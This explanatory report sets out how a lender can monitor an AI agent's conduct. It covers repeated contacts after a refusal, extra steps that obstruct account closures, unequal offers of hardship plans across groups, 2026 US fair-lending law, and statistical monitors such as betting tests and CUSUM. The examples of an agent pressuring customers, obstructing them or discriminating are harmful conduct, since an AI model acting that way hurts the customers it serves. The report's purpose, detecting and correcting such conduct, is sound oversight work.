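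The rule was still on the CFPB's website in August 2026, but enforcement has weakened. Goodwin's *Debt Collection and Debt Settlement* (2026), a law firm's review, describes state authorities stepping in where the CFPB became less active in 2025. The CFPB also asked for comments in 2025 on changing which larger debt collectors it may supervise. National Consumer Law Center and Consumer Federation of America's *Defining Larger Participants of the Consumer Debt Collection Market* (2025) opposes the change.

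### Measures for an agent's log

The lender could calculate five measures from its log. Apart from the Prime figures, the examples are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts in a rolling window | Calls and messages that the lender starts with one person in any seven consecutive days | 14 |
| Contacts after a refusal | Further contacts about an offer after the person declines it, until the person raises it again | 3 |
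| Steps to leave against steps to join | Steps needed to leave divided by steps needed to join | Prime on a computer: 6 ÷ 2 = 3, or 6 ÷ 1 = 6 |
| Completion rate | Requests completed within 30 days, divided by all requests made at least 30 days ago | 55 ÷ 100 = 55% |
| Time to completion | Days until half of all requests are complete, including those that never finish | 20 days |

The window has to roll because calendar weeks can split a burst of contacts. If the agent sends seven messages over a weekend and seven more on Monday and Tuesday, each calendar week contains seven, but a seven-day window that includes all four days contains fourteen. The lender should also look at the most-contacted customers, because an average can hide groups like the 300 people who get daily reminders.

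Counting contacts after a refusal requires software that recognises refusals. "Please stop asking" is easy to classify, but "not right now" could mean next week or never. A language model could classify these replies, and people could check a sample. Debts need separate treatment because a borrower who refuses to pay still owes the money. For optional products, Strahilevitz suggests that a company that keeps asking people who said no to reconsider should ask people who said yes just as often. If the agent asks everyone who declined payment insurance again each month but never asks buyers whether they still want it, the difference in how often it asks the two groups measures the pressure.

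The ratio of steps has a long-standing legal model in a California privacy regulation, quoted by Strahilevitz, that bars businesses from requiring more steps to opt out of the sale of personal data than to opt back in. Comparing the steps to leave with the steps to join works well for subscriptions but can fail badly for loans. A loan application might take 20 exchanges for good reasons, such as checking income, so an agent that needs 15 exchanges to close an account would get an acceptable-looking ratio of 0.75. The lender should then compare closing with something other than joining.

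Time to completion is misleading when it counts only the customers who finish. Suppose 100 customers ask to close their accounts. Forty finish in 2 days, 15 finish on day 20, and 45 never finish. The median time among the 55 who finish is 2 days, but it takes until day 20 for half of all 100 to finish. If the agent became more obstructive and the 15 slow customers also gave up, the average time among finishers would fall from about 7 days to 2, and a lender that tracked only completed closures would record an improvement.

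The completion rate has a different weakness, because some people really do change their minds. A note in the log saying "customer decided to stay" does not prove that the customer did. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, some participants had to answer a question with a double negative, and a third of them accepted the plan by answering yes. Half of those people did not realise they had accepted it.

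According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon knew how many people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime services in the next 30 days. Someone who had changed their mind about cancelling would probably have used the membership. The lender could use the same follow-up measure for credit cards and savings accounts, and for loans it could check how many people ask again within three months. Neither figure would identify everyone who gave up, but a large number would be hard to explain as people changing their minds.

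### How small losses add up

The shares of people who continue past each step multiply, just as the pass rates did in the hiring pipeline. Take a closure process with five steps that each keep 90% of customers, and start with 1,000 people:

| After step | Customers remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
| 2 | 810 |
| 3 | 729 |
| 4 | 656 |
| 5 | 590 |

If each of five steps keeps 90% of customers, only 59% finish (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Out of 1,000 customers, 410 would fail to close their accounts, but a trigger set to fire when any step loses more than 15% would never fire. For 90% to finish all five steps, each step would have to keep about 97.9%. Even smaller losses per step can produce a fall like the one reported at Amazon, since three extra steps that each keep 95% of people reduce completions by 14% (0.95³ = 0.86).

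In practice, the shares will differ from step to step. People who reach the fourth question may be more determined than those who were asked the first, so fewer may leave at later steps. The multiplication still works if the lender uses the actual share for each step, and those shares also show where most people leave.

Obstruction accounts for only some of the 410. To estimate how many, the lender could send a random half of closure requests through a short process with one identity check. If 92% of those customers finish, compared with 59% in the long process, the extra steps stop about 33 in every 100 people who ask to close. Luguri and Strahilevitz's control group serves the same purpose, and companies are familiar with this kind of test. The FTC alleges that Amazon tested clearer sign-up pages in four successive years and undid the changes each time after finding that subscriptions fell.

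### When friction protects people

Some steps protect the customer. A thief with a stolen password could close a savings account and take the balance, so the agent should check who is asking. A waiting period gives someone time to back out of a loan they took in a hurry. If the monitor treated every extra step as harmful, the lender might remove checks that customers need.

The best answer is to compare the process with a task that carries a similar risk but that the lender wants customers to finish. Suppose the log contains these typical figures:

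| Task | Exchanges | Does the lender gain if the customer gives up? |
|---|---|---|
| Send $5,000 to a new payee | 2 | No |
| Raise a credit limit by $5,000 | 2 | No |
| Close an account that holds $5,000 | 6 | Yes |

A thief could do about as much damage with any of these. Security might explain two of the six exchanges in the last row, but the lender would need another explanation for the other four. The same comparison works for waiting periods. If the lender makes people wait three days to leave but lets them borrow at once, it is probably not trying to protect them from hasty decisions.

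Reminders can also protect people, since a message the day before a late fee may save a borrower $30. The lender could compare how often the agent sends payment reminders with how often it sends reminders that cost the lender money. If the agent writes five times about a missed payment but only once about a hardship plan about to expire, concern for the borrower doesn't explain the difference.

Strahilevitz accepts that not every design has to be symmetrical, and says it is fine to obstruct options that few consumers would prefer. In any month, few of the lender's 10,000 customers want to close an account, but nearly all of those who ask to close one want to, so the test of what consumers prefer should apply to the people who ask.

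Comparison works less well when there is no similar task. If a customer has died, the lender needs a death certificate and proof that the person writing has authority over the estate, and few other tasks are comparable. Comparison also fails if the agent is equally slow at everything. If closing an account and changing an address each take six exchanges, the ratio is 1 even though both may be unreasonable, so the lender would still need a fixed limit on exchanges.

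The hardest steps to judge are those that protect some customers and obstruct others. Suppose an extra identity check stops 100 of 1,000 closure requests, and 3 of the 100 turn out to be from thieves and 97 from customers entitled to close their accounts. If most of the 97 finish closing their accounts the next day, the check is probably worth keeping. If most give up and keep paying fees, the lender should look for a check that catches the same thieves and stops fewer customers.

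## How is unequal treatment found when each decision looks justified?

Unlike pressure and obstruction, unequal treatment doesn't show up in one customer's record, so someone has to compare customers to find it. US regulators and lenders have made such comparisons for decades, because a loan officer who discriminates can usually find an acceptable reason for each refusal. They measure the gap between two groups, check whether legitimate differences between the customers explain it, and consider whether another policy would serve the business as well with a smaller gap.

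### Three measures of one gap

Suppose 1,000 of the lender's customers in group A and 1,000 in group B are behind on their payments. The agent offers a hardship plan to 300 people in A and 240 in B, so the adverse impact ratio is again 0.80.

The four-fifths rule comes from the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which cover hiring and promotion. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher one generally doesn't. The lender's ratio is exactly 0.80, and one fewer offer in B would put it below the threshold. Lenders have borrowed the ratio as a rough first screen, but passing it doesn't rule out adverse impact. Even under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant.

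The ratio also doesn't show how many people a gap affects. Offer rates of 3% and 2.4% give the same 0.80 as rates of 90% and 72%, but group B gets 6 fewer plans per 1,000 people than group A in the first case and 180 fewer in the second. The ratio also depends on which outcome the lender counts. When 30% and 24% of the two groups get a plan, 70% and 76% do not, and dividing the smaller of those shares by the larger gives 0.92, which looks closer to equal treatment.

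Some outcomes are amounts, such as the length of a plan or a risk score. For these, analysts use the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average for B − average for A) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies within the groups. If plans average 6 months in A and 5.4 months in B, with a standard deviation of 2 months, the SMD is −0.3. A rough convention from psychology calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever the sign. That convention takes no account of how much 18 days of lower payments matter to someone who is short of rent.

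An analyst can also calculate an SMD for the offers themselves by counting an offer as 1 and no offer as 0. The three measures then disagree about whether the lender should worry:

| Measure | Result | Threshold | Does it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.80 | Below 0.80 | No, by a single offer |
| Difference in rates | 6 points | More than 5 points (the lender's own trigger) | Yes |
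| SMD, ignoring the sign | 0.14 | 0.2 or more | No |

The lender should therefore choose its measure before it looks at the data. None of the three measures accounts for differences that arise by chance, whose likely size depends on how many decisions the monitor has reviewed.

### Splitting the customers by arrears

The agent might have a good reason for the gap. Suppose it takes account of how far behind each customer is:

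| Arrears | Offers in group A | Offers in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 280 of 800 (35%) | 196 of 560 (35%) |
| High | 20 of 200 (10%) | 44 of 440 (10%) |
| All | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

The two groups have identical offer rates at each level of arrears. Group B gets fewer plans overall because 44% of its members have high arrears, compared with 20% in group A.

Splitting customers by arrears level can also reveal a gap that doesn't show in the totals. Suppose a third group has 900 low-arrears customers and 100 high-arrears ones, and the agent offers plans to 297 of the low-arrears customers and 3 of the high-arrears ones. The total is 300, the same as in group A, so a trigger that looked only at totals would not fire. But the rates are 33% and 3%, each lower than group A's rate at the same arrears level.

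A table works for one or two factors. With five factors at four levels each, there would be 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of people in group B. Regression deals with this by estimating the contribution of every factor at once. With arrears as the only control, a simple version is

offer rate = a + b × (high arrears) + c × (group B),

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the customer and 0 if it doesn't. If the analyst leaves arrears out, c is −0.06, the raw gap. With arrears included, a is 0.35, b is −0.25 and c is 0. The two results fit together, because group B's share of high-arrears customers is 0.24 larger and 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. (Analysts usually prefer logistic regression, which keeps predicted rates between 0 and 1, but the reasoning is much the same.)

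If c stayed at −0.04 after the analyst included every legitimate factor in the data, a customer in B would be four percentage points less likely to get a plan than a customer in A with an equivalent file. That would be strong grounds for an investigation, though a factor missing from the data could still explain the gap.

### When arrears do not clear the agent

A factor that explains the gap does not necessarily justify it. It is a little odd that the customers in the most trouble get the fewest hardship plans. Perhaps plans rarely work for people who are that far behind, in which case it is sensible to consider arrears. The lender can check its own records to see whether plans work just as well for customers with high arrears. If they do, arrears do not justify the gap.

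The agent may also have caused the arrears. Suppose both groups started with 800 low-arrears customers and 200 high-arrears ones. The agent then took longer to answer people in group B, and 240 of them slid from low to high arrears while they waited. At a difference of 25 percentage points in the offer rate, that cost the group 60 plans, which is the entire gap. Using arrears on the day the agent first made contact brings the gap back:

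| Arrears at first contact | Offers in group A | Offers in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 280 of 800 (35%) | 220 of 800 (27.5%) |
| High | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Statisticians call arrears a bad control in this situation because they are a consequence of the unequal treatment, so adjusting for them hides part of it. Adjusting for notes the agent wrote itself is risky for a similar reason. If the agent marks customers in B as "uncooperative" more readily, a regression that includes the mark will make the gap look like a result of differences in cooperation.

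Harm can also come from an earlier agent. If a lending agent charged Black customers higher interest rates, as the models in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiments recommended, those customers would have larger payments and probably larger arrears. A collections agent could then treat the arrears as a neutral fact about each customer.

An analyst who studies only the customers who asked about a plan will also miss any customers the agent discouraged from asking. The safest design starts with everyone who fell behind, uses facts that someone other than the agent recorded before its first contact, and fixes the list of controls before anyone sees the result. If arrears pass these checks and the lender can show that they predict whether a plan will help, the agent is cleared of unequal treatment in offering plans, but not in the terms of the plans or the number of reminders.

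### Comparing similar files

Regression gives an average, so an investigator also needs to look at individual cases. In a comparative file review, an examiner compares the files of customers from each group whose circumstances were nearly the same. Unlike a paired test, which uses invented cases, this review examines decisions that affected real people.

The reading can reveal differences that a database doesn't record. For example, when two customers send the same incomplete form, the agent may ask one for the missing page but deny the other the plan because the form is incomplete. Each action follows the rules, and the second customer would never know that someone else got help. The monitor that Gupta and colleagues built could speed up the search for such pairs.

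Matched pairs are persuasive, which makes them easy to misuse. As in a paired test, the two customers in some pairs will get different outcomes by chance alone. Suppose the examiner matches each of the 560 low-arrears customers in B with one in A, and the agent gives each customer the plan at random with a probability of 35%. Only the customer in A would get the plan in about 127 pairs, and only the customer in B would get it in about another 127. An investigator who showed a court only the first set would make a fair agent look biased against B.

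One-to-one matching also leaves out 240 high-arrears customers in B, because B has 440 of them and A has only 200. If reviewers drop those 240, they examine the borrowers in the most trouble the least.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

Even a justified policy may have a fairer substitute. The NCRC's *CFPB Final Rule Dismantles Disparate Impact Under ECOA*, a statement from a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, gives the example of a minimum loan amount, which can exclude people who want a small mortgage. The lender may have a reason for the minimum, since small loans earn less, but a lower minimum might also cover its costs.

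To search for such an alternative, the lender lists other versions of its policy, estimates how each would have performed on past cases, and calculates the gap each would have produced. With invented figures, and with a plan counting as successful if the borrower is up to date a year later, the results might look like this:

| What the agent considers | Plans to A | Plans to B | Ratio | Successful plans |
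|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 324 of 540 |
| Arrears and any recent drop in income | 285 | 255 | 0.89 | 324 of 540 |
| Only a recent drop in income | 272 | 268 | 0.99 | 297 of 540 |

The second policy is better than the first for group B and costs the lender nothing, so keeping the first would be hard to defend. The third nearly closes the gap, but 27 fewer plans succeed, and no statistical test can show whether the smaller gap is worth that loss.

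Versions of a language-model agent could differ in their instructions, their tools or the customer details they can read. The search is easy to run because the lender can replay old files through each version. But if the lender tries 200 versions and picks the best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck, so it needs to test the winner on cases it didn't use to choose it. Replays also can't show how customers would have responded to different messages, or whether plans that the old agent never offered would have succeeded. The lender would need a trial with real customers to find out.

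The lender must also keep group membership out of the agent's decisions. Instructing the agent to approve more people in B, unlike comparing the policies by their effects on each group, would treat individuals differently because of their group, which could itself be illegal.

### Checking how the plans turned out

The outcome test, an idea associated with the economist Gary Becker, avoids the argument over controls. If the agent demands more from customers in B before offering them a plan, those it accepts should be unusually strong candidates, so their plans should succeed more often. A higher success rate in B would suggest bias against B.

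The weakness is that discrimination concerns the lowest chance of success the agent will accept, while the test compares averages over everyone who got a plan. Many of those people were well above the bar. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and it can mislead an analyst badly:

| Group | Lowest chance of success the agent accepts | People who get plans | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
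| A | 50% | 150 with a 50% chance, 150 with a 90% chance | 70% |
| B, same bar | 50% | 180 with a 50% chance, 60 with a 90% chance | 60% |
| B, higher bar | 60% | 180 with a 60% chance, 60 with an 80% chance | 65% |

In the second row, the agent applies the same standard to both groups, yet the lower success rate in B suggests that it favours B. In the third row, the agent demands more from customers in B, but the test still suggests that it favours B, because group A contains more people who were almost certain to succeed.

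The solution is to compare borderline cases. If the agent gives no explicit score, the borderline isn't obvious, but the lender could run the agent several times on each file and pick out the customers who get a plan in about half of the runs. If these customers succeed more often in B than in A, the agent is probably holding B to a higher standard. The lender has to wait a year for the results, which also depend on what counts as success. For example, a borrower who keeps up with payments by skipping rent would count as a success.

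### Estimating group membership from names and addresses

All these tests require data on who is in which group. US rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about their race, except for mortgages and a few other cases. Analysts therefore estimate it, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta has used a version of BISG on its advertising audiences.

BISG starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then updates them with the customer's neighbourhood:

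P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a customer's surname are white and 40% are Black, leaving out other groups for simplicity. The customer's neighbourhood is home to 2 of every 100,000 white people in the country and 8 of every 100,000 Black people. The weights are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for white and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 for Black, so the estimated chance that the customer is Black is 3.2 / (1.2 + 3.2), or 73%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

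The analyst can assign each person to a group if the probability that they belong to it passes a cutoff such as 80%, or split each person between groups according to the probabilities. With the second method, a customer with a 73% probability of being Black and a 27% probability of being white counts as 0.73 of a Black customer and 0.27 of a white one. Both methods produce errors that can make the measured gap too large or too small.

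Random errors in group labels shrink the measured gap between groups. If a fifth of the people labelled A belong to B, and a fifth of those labelled B belong to A, true rates of 30% and 24% are measured as 28.8% and 25.2%. The ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and the gap falls from 6 points to 3.6, so the lender's five-point trigger no longer fires.

**A cutoff can exaggerate the disparity.** People in segregated neighbourhoods are easier to classify by group. Suppose half of group B lives in such neighbourhoods and gets plans 20% of the time, while the other half lives in mixed areas and gets them 28% of the time. If only the first half passes the cutoff, B's measured rate is 20% instead of 24%, and its ratio to A's 30% falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

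**Splitting people between groups by probability can hide direct discrimination.** BISG estimates a person's group from their surname and address, but an agent that reads messages may also react to a dialect or a mention of a particular church. Suppose customers share a surname and neighbourhood, half are in group A and half in group B, and the agent offers plans to 40% of those in A and 20% of those in B. BISG gives all of them the same probability of being in A, so both groups appear to get plans at a rate of 30%.

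A lender that also issues mortgages can measure some of these errors, because it generally has to ask mortgage customers their race and can compare their answers with the estimates. Those customers may be richer than the ones with car loans, though, so the errors might be different for car loans.

### What US law allows in 2026

Under US law, disparate treatment occurs when a lender treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), recognised both from 1977. Under its "effects test", a neutral policy with unequal effects could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well "by means that are less disparate in their impact".

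The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April and in force since 21 July, removed the effects test. The CFPB reads ECOA as not allowing claims based on effects alone. A lender still breaks the law if it uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a guide to the regulation, lists servicing and collection among the activities the regulation covers, so the change applies to hardship plans as well as new loans.

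The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics but lacks language about consequences. Laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted effects-based claims include such language, for example "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB also argues that fear of these claims pushes lenders to adjust their policies by race, which raises constitutional concerns, and may discourage AI models that could widen access to credit. Supporters expect clearer rules. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on consumer-finance law, argues that lenders previously faced scrutiny even without intentional discrimination or a clearly defined violation.

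Opponents answer that the phrase "on the basis of" supports them. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and Congress wrote ECOA with that case in mind. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Other critics, commenting on the proposal, stressed that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB accepts that the congressional reports support effects-based claims, but gives more weight to the text of the law.

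The strongest objection to the CFPB's position is that the Fair Housing Act's section on lending, like ECOA, has no wording about effects, yet the Supreme Court read it to cover them in 2015. The CFPB replies that a neighbouring section has such wording, and that the lending section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intent mattered. ECOA has neither, which is a real difference, but the Court explained its reading of the lending section so briefly that it is hard to predict how it would read ECOA.

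Lower courts haven't settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed without deciding that it does, and two have accepted this with little analysis. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, so a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May. Two of those three, BLDS and SolasAI, sell the kind of analysis that lenders use to test for disparities. According to a post on Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit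 on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Neither court appears to have ruled yet.

People can still bring effects-based claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes. In January, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed to repeal its regulations on such claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that this would leave the standards entirely to the courts. The repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. HUD does not seem to have issued a final rule.

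Some states also allow such claims. New Jersey recently adopted detailed regulations that apply disparate impact to lending, and California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York have strong laws of their own. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

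The lender's legal risk therefore depends on the type of loan and the state. A gap in plans for mortgage customers could still lead to a federal claim based on effects. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, a claim based on effects would have to rest mainly on state law, unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

### A gap as a warning sign

The tests detect unequal treatment as well as they did before the legal change. Even if no one can sue over a six-point gap, it may be the first sign of something that every version of the law forbids. If the gap persists between customers with equivalent files, the agent may be reacting to their names, which could be disparate treatment.

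The law firm Husch Blackwell advises lenders to keep their statistical monitoring, partly because of state law and the Fair Housing Act. In *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the firm also reads the rule as a signal that lenders may still estimate customers' race to check their own compliance. But the CFPB declined to confirm this when lenders asked, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left the courts to decide whether a statistical imbalance alone can prove disparate treatment.

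Lenders may well monitor less. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the CFPB expects the rule's benefits for lenders to include lower monitoring, training and litigation demands. The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers may have less legal protection or find it harder to get credit. National banks also face less outside checking. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that their federal supervisor has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

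The emphasis on intention doesn't suit AI agents. When a loan officer uses postcodes to avoid Black customers, an investigator can look for emails or question the officer. If an agent has learned to respond less generously to applicants who write in a certain way, no person chose that factor, and the lender's staff may not know about it. Comparing how the agent treats different groups is one of the few ways to find out.

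## How many actions must a monitor see before it can tell?

Some triggers need very few actions. If the lender allows seven messages a week, the eighth breaks the limit, and the monitor can detect this by counting. A gap between groups is harder to judge because it could be due to chance. An agent that treats two groups identically will still usually offer them slightly different numbers of hardship plans, just as two people who each toss a fair coin ten times will usually get different numbers of heads. The monitor needs enough cases to distinguish a real difference in treatment from chance.

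### Cases needed to find a gap

The number of cases depends on the size of the gap and on how often the lender is willing to be wrong. Statisticians commonly choose a significance level of 5%, which means that a fair agent causes a false alarm 5% of the time, and a power of 80%, which means that the test finds a real gap of the expected size 80% of the time. If the true offer rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many cases:

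n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 30% and 24%, n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.0036, or about 855.

| True offer rates | Gap | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 10 points | 290 |
| 30% and 24% | 6 points | 855 |
| 30% and 27% | 3 points | 3,550 |
| 30% and 29% | 1 point | 32,600 |

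Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Suppose 200 of the lender's customers fall behind each month, half from each group. The lender would need eight or nine months to find a six-point gap, and by then about 51 people in group B would have missed out on a plan. Finding a one-point gap would take 27 years.

Each case must also be a different person. Sixty messages to one customer don't count as 60 cases, because how the agent treats someone one day is a good guide to how it will treat them the next. Errors in group labels also increase the number of cases needed, because they shrink the measured gap. If a fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, the lender needs about 2,380 cases per group instead of 855.

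### Small deployments and small groups

A small lender with 100 late customers in each group would find a six-point gap only about 16% of the time. A large lender with 1,900 late customers in group A but only 100 in group B would find it about 28% of the time. More data on group A would hardly help, because even with unlimited records for A, the lender would need about 400 late customers in B to find the gap 80% of the time.

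A trigger that ignores sample size gives more false alarms when the groups are small. If the true rate is 27% in both groups, the lender's five-point trigger fires by chance about 1% of the time with 1,000 customers in each group, but nearly 40% of the time with 100.

One remedy is to smooth the rates while data are scarce. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks such gaps live and lets the user pull early estimates towards an expected value. For example, the monitor could start as if it had already seen 50 customers with an offer rate of 27%. If three of the first five real customers get plans, the estimate is 30% instead of 60%. Smoothing prevents false alarms in the first week but also delays real ones.

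A small lender can get more cases by running paired tests, since it can put thousands of invented files through its agent. It can also report what has already happened without any test. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish past outcomes, which a monitor can calculate exactly, from the underlying tendency, which it has to estimate. If 12 fewer people in group B got plans, that is a fact about those people, even if it is not strong evidence about the agent.

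### Looking at the data every week

The formula assumes that the lender waits for all 855 cases and then tests once. A monitor is supposed to raise the alarm early, so the lender will be tempted to run the test every week as the data come in. Each extra look is another chance for a random swing to cross the line, and the lender will act on the first one that does. For a fair agent tested at the 5% level at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm grows like this:

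| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

The chance that a monitor has made at least one error keeps growing as it repeats its check. It grows more slowly than it would with fresh data each time, because each check reuses the earlier cases. Cano and colleagues note that a monitor with a fixed chance of error at each point in time will almost surely be wrong at least once on an endless run.

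*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. This risk can be much higher than the chance of a false alarm at a single step. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector meant to flag 5% of an agent's harmless calls, and 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. The figure would have been about 69% if the flags were independent, but they tend to cluster in the same episodes.

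### Betting against a fair agent

A sequential test stays valid however often someone checks it. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one around an imaginary gambler who suspects that a system is unfair and bets on its decisions. If she gets rich, the system is probably unfair. For the lender, the test works as follows:

1. The gambler starts with wealth of 1.
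2. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive stake is a bet that group A will do better.
3. The monitor records each decision as 1 for a plan and 0 for no plan, and subtracts B's result from A's.
4. It multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ × (difference).
5. It raises an alarm if her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate the lender will accept. For α = 5%, that is 20.

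Here is a short run with the stake fixed at 0.2:

| Pair | Customer from A | Customer from B | Difference | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan | No plan | +1 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | No plan | No plan | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | No plan | Plan | −1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Plan | No plan | +1 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Plan | Plan | 0 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 6 | Plan | No plan | +1 | 1.2 | 1.38 |

Three of the four pairs that differed favoured group A, but her wealth is still far below the 20 needed to trigger the alarm. She would need 15 more wins in a row to reach it.

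The limit on false alarms comes from a 1939 result called Ville's inequality. If the agent is fair, every bet has an average gain of zero, so her average wealth stays at 1 whatever stakes she chooses. Suppose she stops playing as soon as she reaches 20, which happens with probability p. Those runs contribute 20p to her average wealth, and no other run can offset that because her wealth never falls below zero. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. Since p is the chance that she ever reaches 20, the lender can check after each customer and stop whenever it likes.

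The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the stake. With true rates of 30% and 24%, A's customer alone gets a plan in 22.8% of pairs, and B's alone in 16.8%. With a stake of 0.2, the money would reach 20 after about 730 pairs on average. With the best fixed stake, about 0.15, it would take about 660. A stake of 0.5 would usually lose money even though the gap is real. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and adjust it after each result. Learning the stake takes time, so the real test needs more pairs than these figures suggest.

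The sequential test helps most when the gap is larger than expected. If the agent offered plans to 30% of group A and 10% of group B, the test would reach 20 after about 50 pairs with a well-chosen stake. A lender that had planned a single test for a six-point gap would have to wait until its 855th case.

Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs is at most a constant times (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the true gap. This bound shows how the waiting time changes with the gap, but it is poor for planning. With the proof's constants, a six-point gap could take about 308,000 pairs.

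If the lender wants to ignore small gaps, the test can include a tolerance ε. The gambler then splits her money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and the alarm sounds when her money in either game reaches 2/α times the amount she started with in that game. With the tolerance, Δ − ε replaces Δ in the formula. If the true gap is six points and the tolerance is five, the monitor has to detect a difference of one point, which takes at least 36 times as long as detecting a difference of six. With 1,000 customers in each group, the lender can therefore be fairly sure that a gap exists, but not that it exceeds five points.

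### How the betting test performed

Chugg and colleagues compared their test with two ways of repeating an ordinary test. Both collect a batch of decisions, test it, and collect another batch if the result is not significant. The naive version uses the same significance level every time. The corrected version halves the level with each batch (2.5%, 1.25% and so on), so that the levels always add up to less than 5%.

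The experiments used models trained on three datasets. The gap between groups was about 3 percentage points for credit defaults, 9 for US census data and 6 for health insurance. (The main text gives the census gap as about 1.1, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the 0.09 in the appendix must be right.) To measure false alarms, the experiments also included a fair version of each model, made by raising the lower group's scores until the averages matched. Each test was run 300 times at each setting.

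The naive version produced far too many false alarms. It occasionally stopped sooner than the betting test, but only with a false positive rate above 50%. The corrected version kept false alarms down when the model stayed the same, but it was slower. The betting test stayed within its false positive limit and was almost always the fastest at any given false positive rate.

In another experiment, the model was fair for 400 steps and then became unfair. All the tests took longer to detect the unfairness. The corrected version sometimes exceeded its false alarm limit because its guarantee assumes that the data don't change over time, but the betting test's guarantee still held.

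This is good evidence against repeating an ordinary test, as a busy compliance team probably would. It is weaker evidence about which sequential test is best, since the paper leaves that comparison to earlier work. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same approach to a single agent run. It adds a sequential test to any verifier, a model that scores an agent's steps, to control how often it raises false alarms.

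### Catching a change

An agent may behave well for a year and then get worse after a software update. The classic tool for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s. It adds up how far each result exceeds a reference value k, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Suppose the agent normally needs two or three exchanges to close an account. The lender sets k at 3 and raises an alarm when S goes above 5. After the third closure, an update makes the agent more obstructive.

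| Closure | Exchanges (x) | x − 3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fourth closure after the update. The reset makes detection this fast. Without the reset, 100 earlier closures of two exchanges each would have built up a credit of 100, and the agent could have averaged 4.5 exchanges per closure for another 67 closures before using up that credit.

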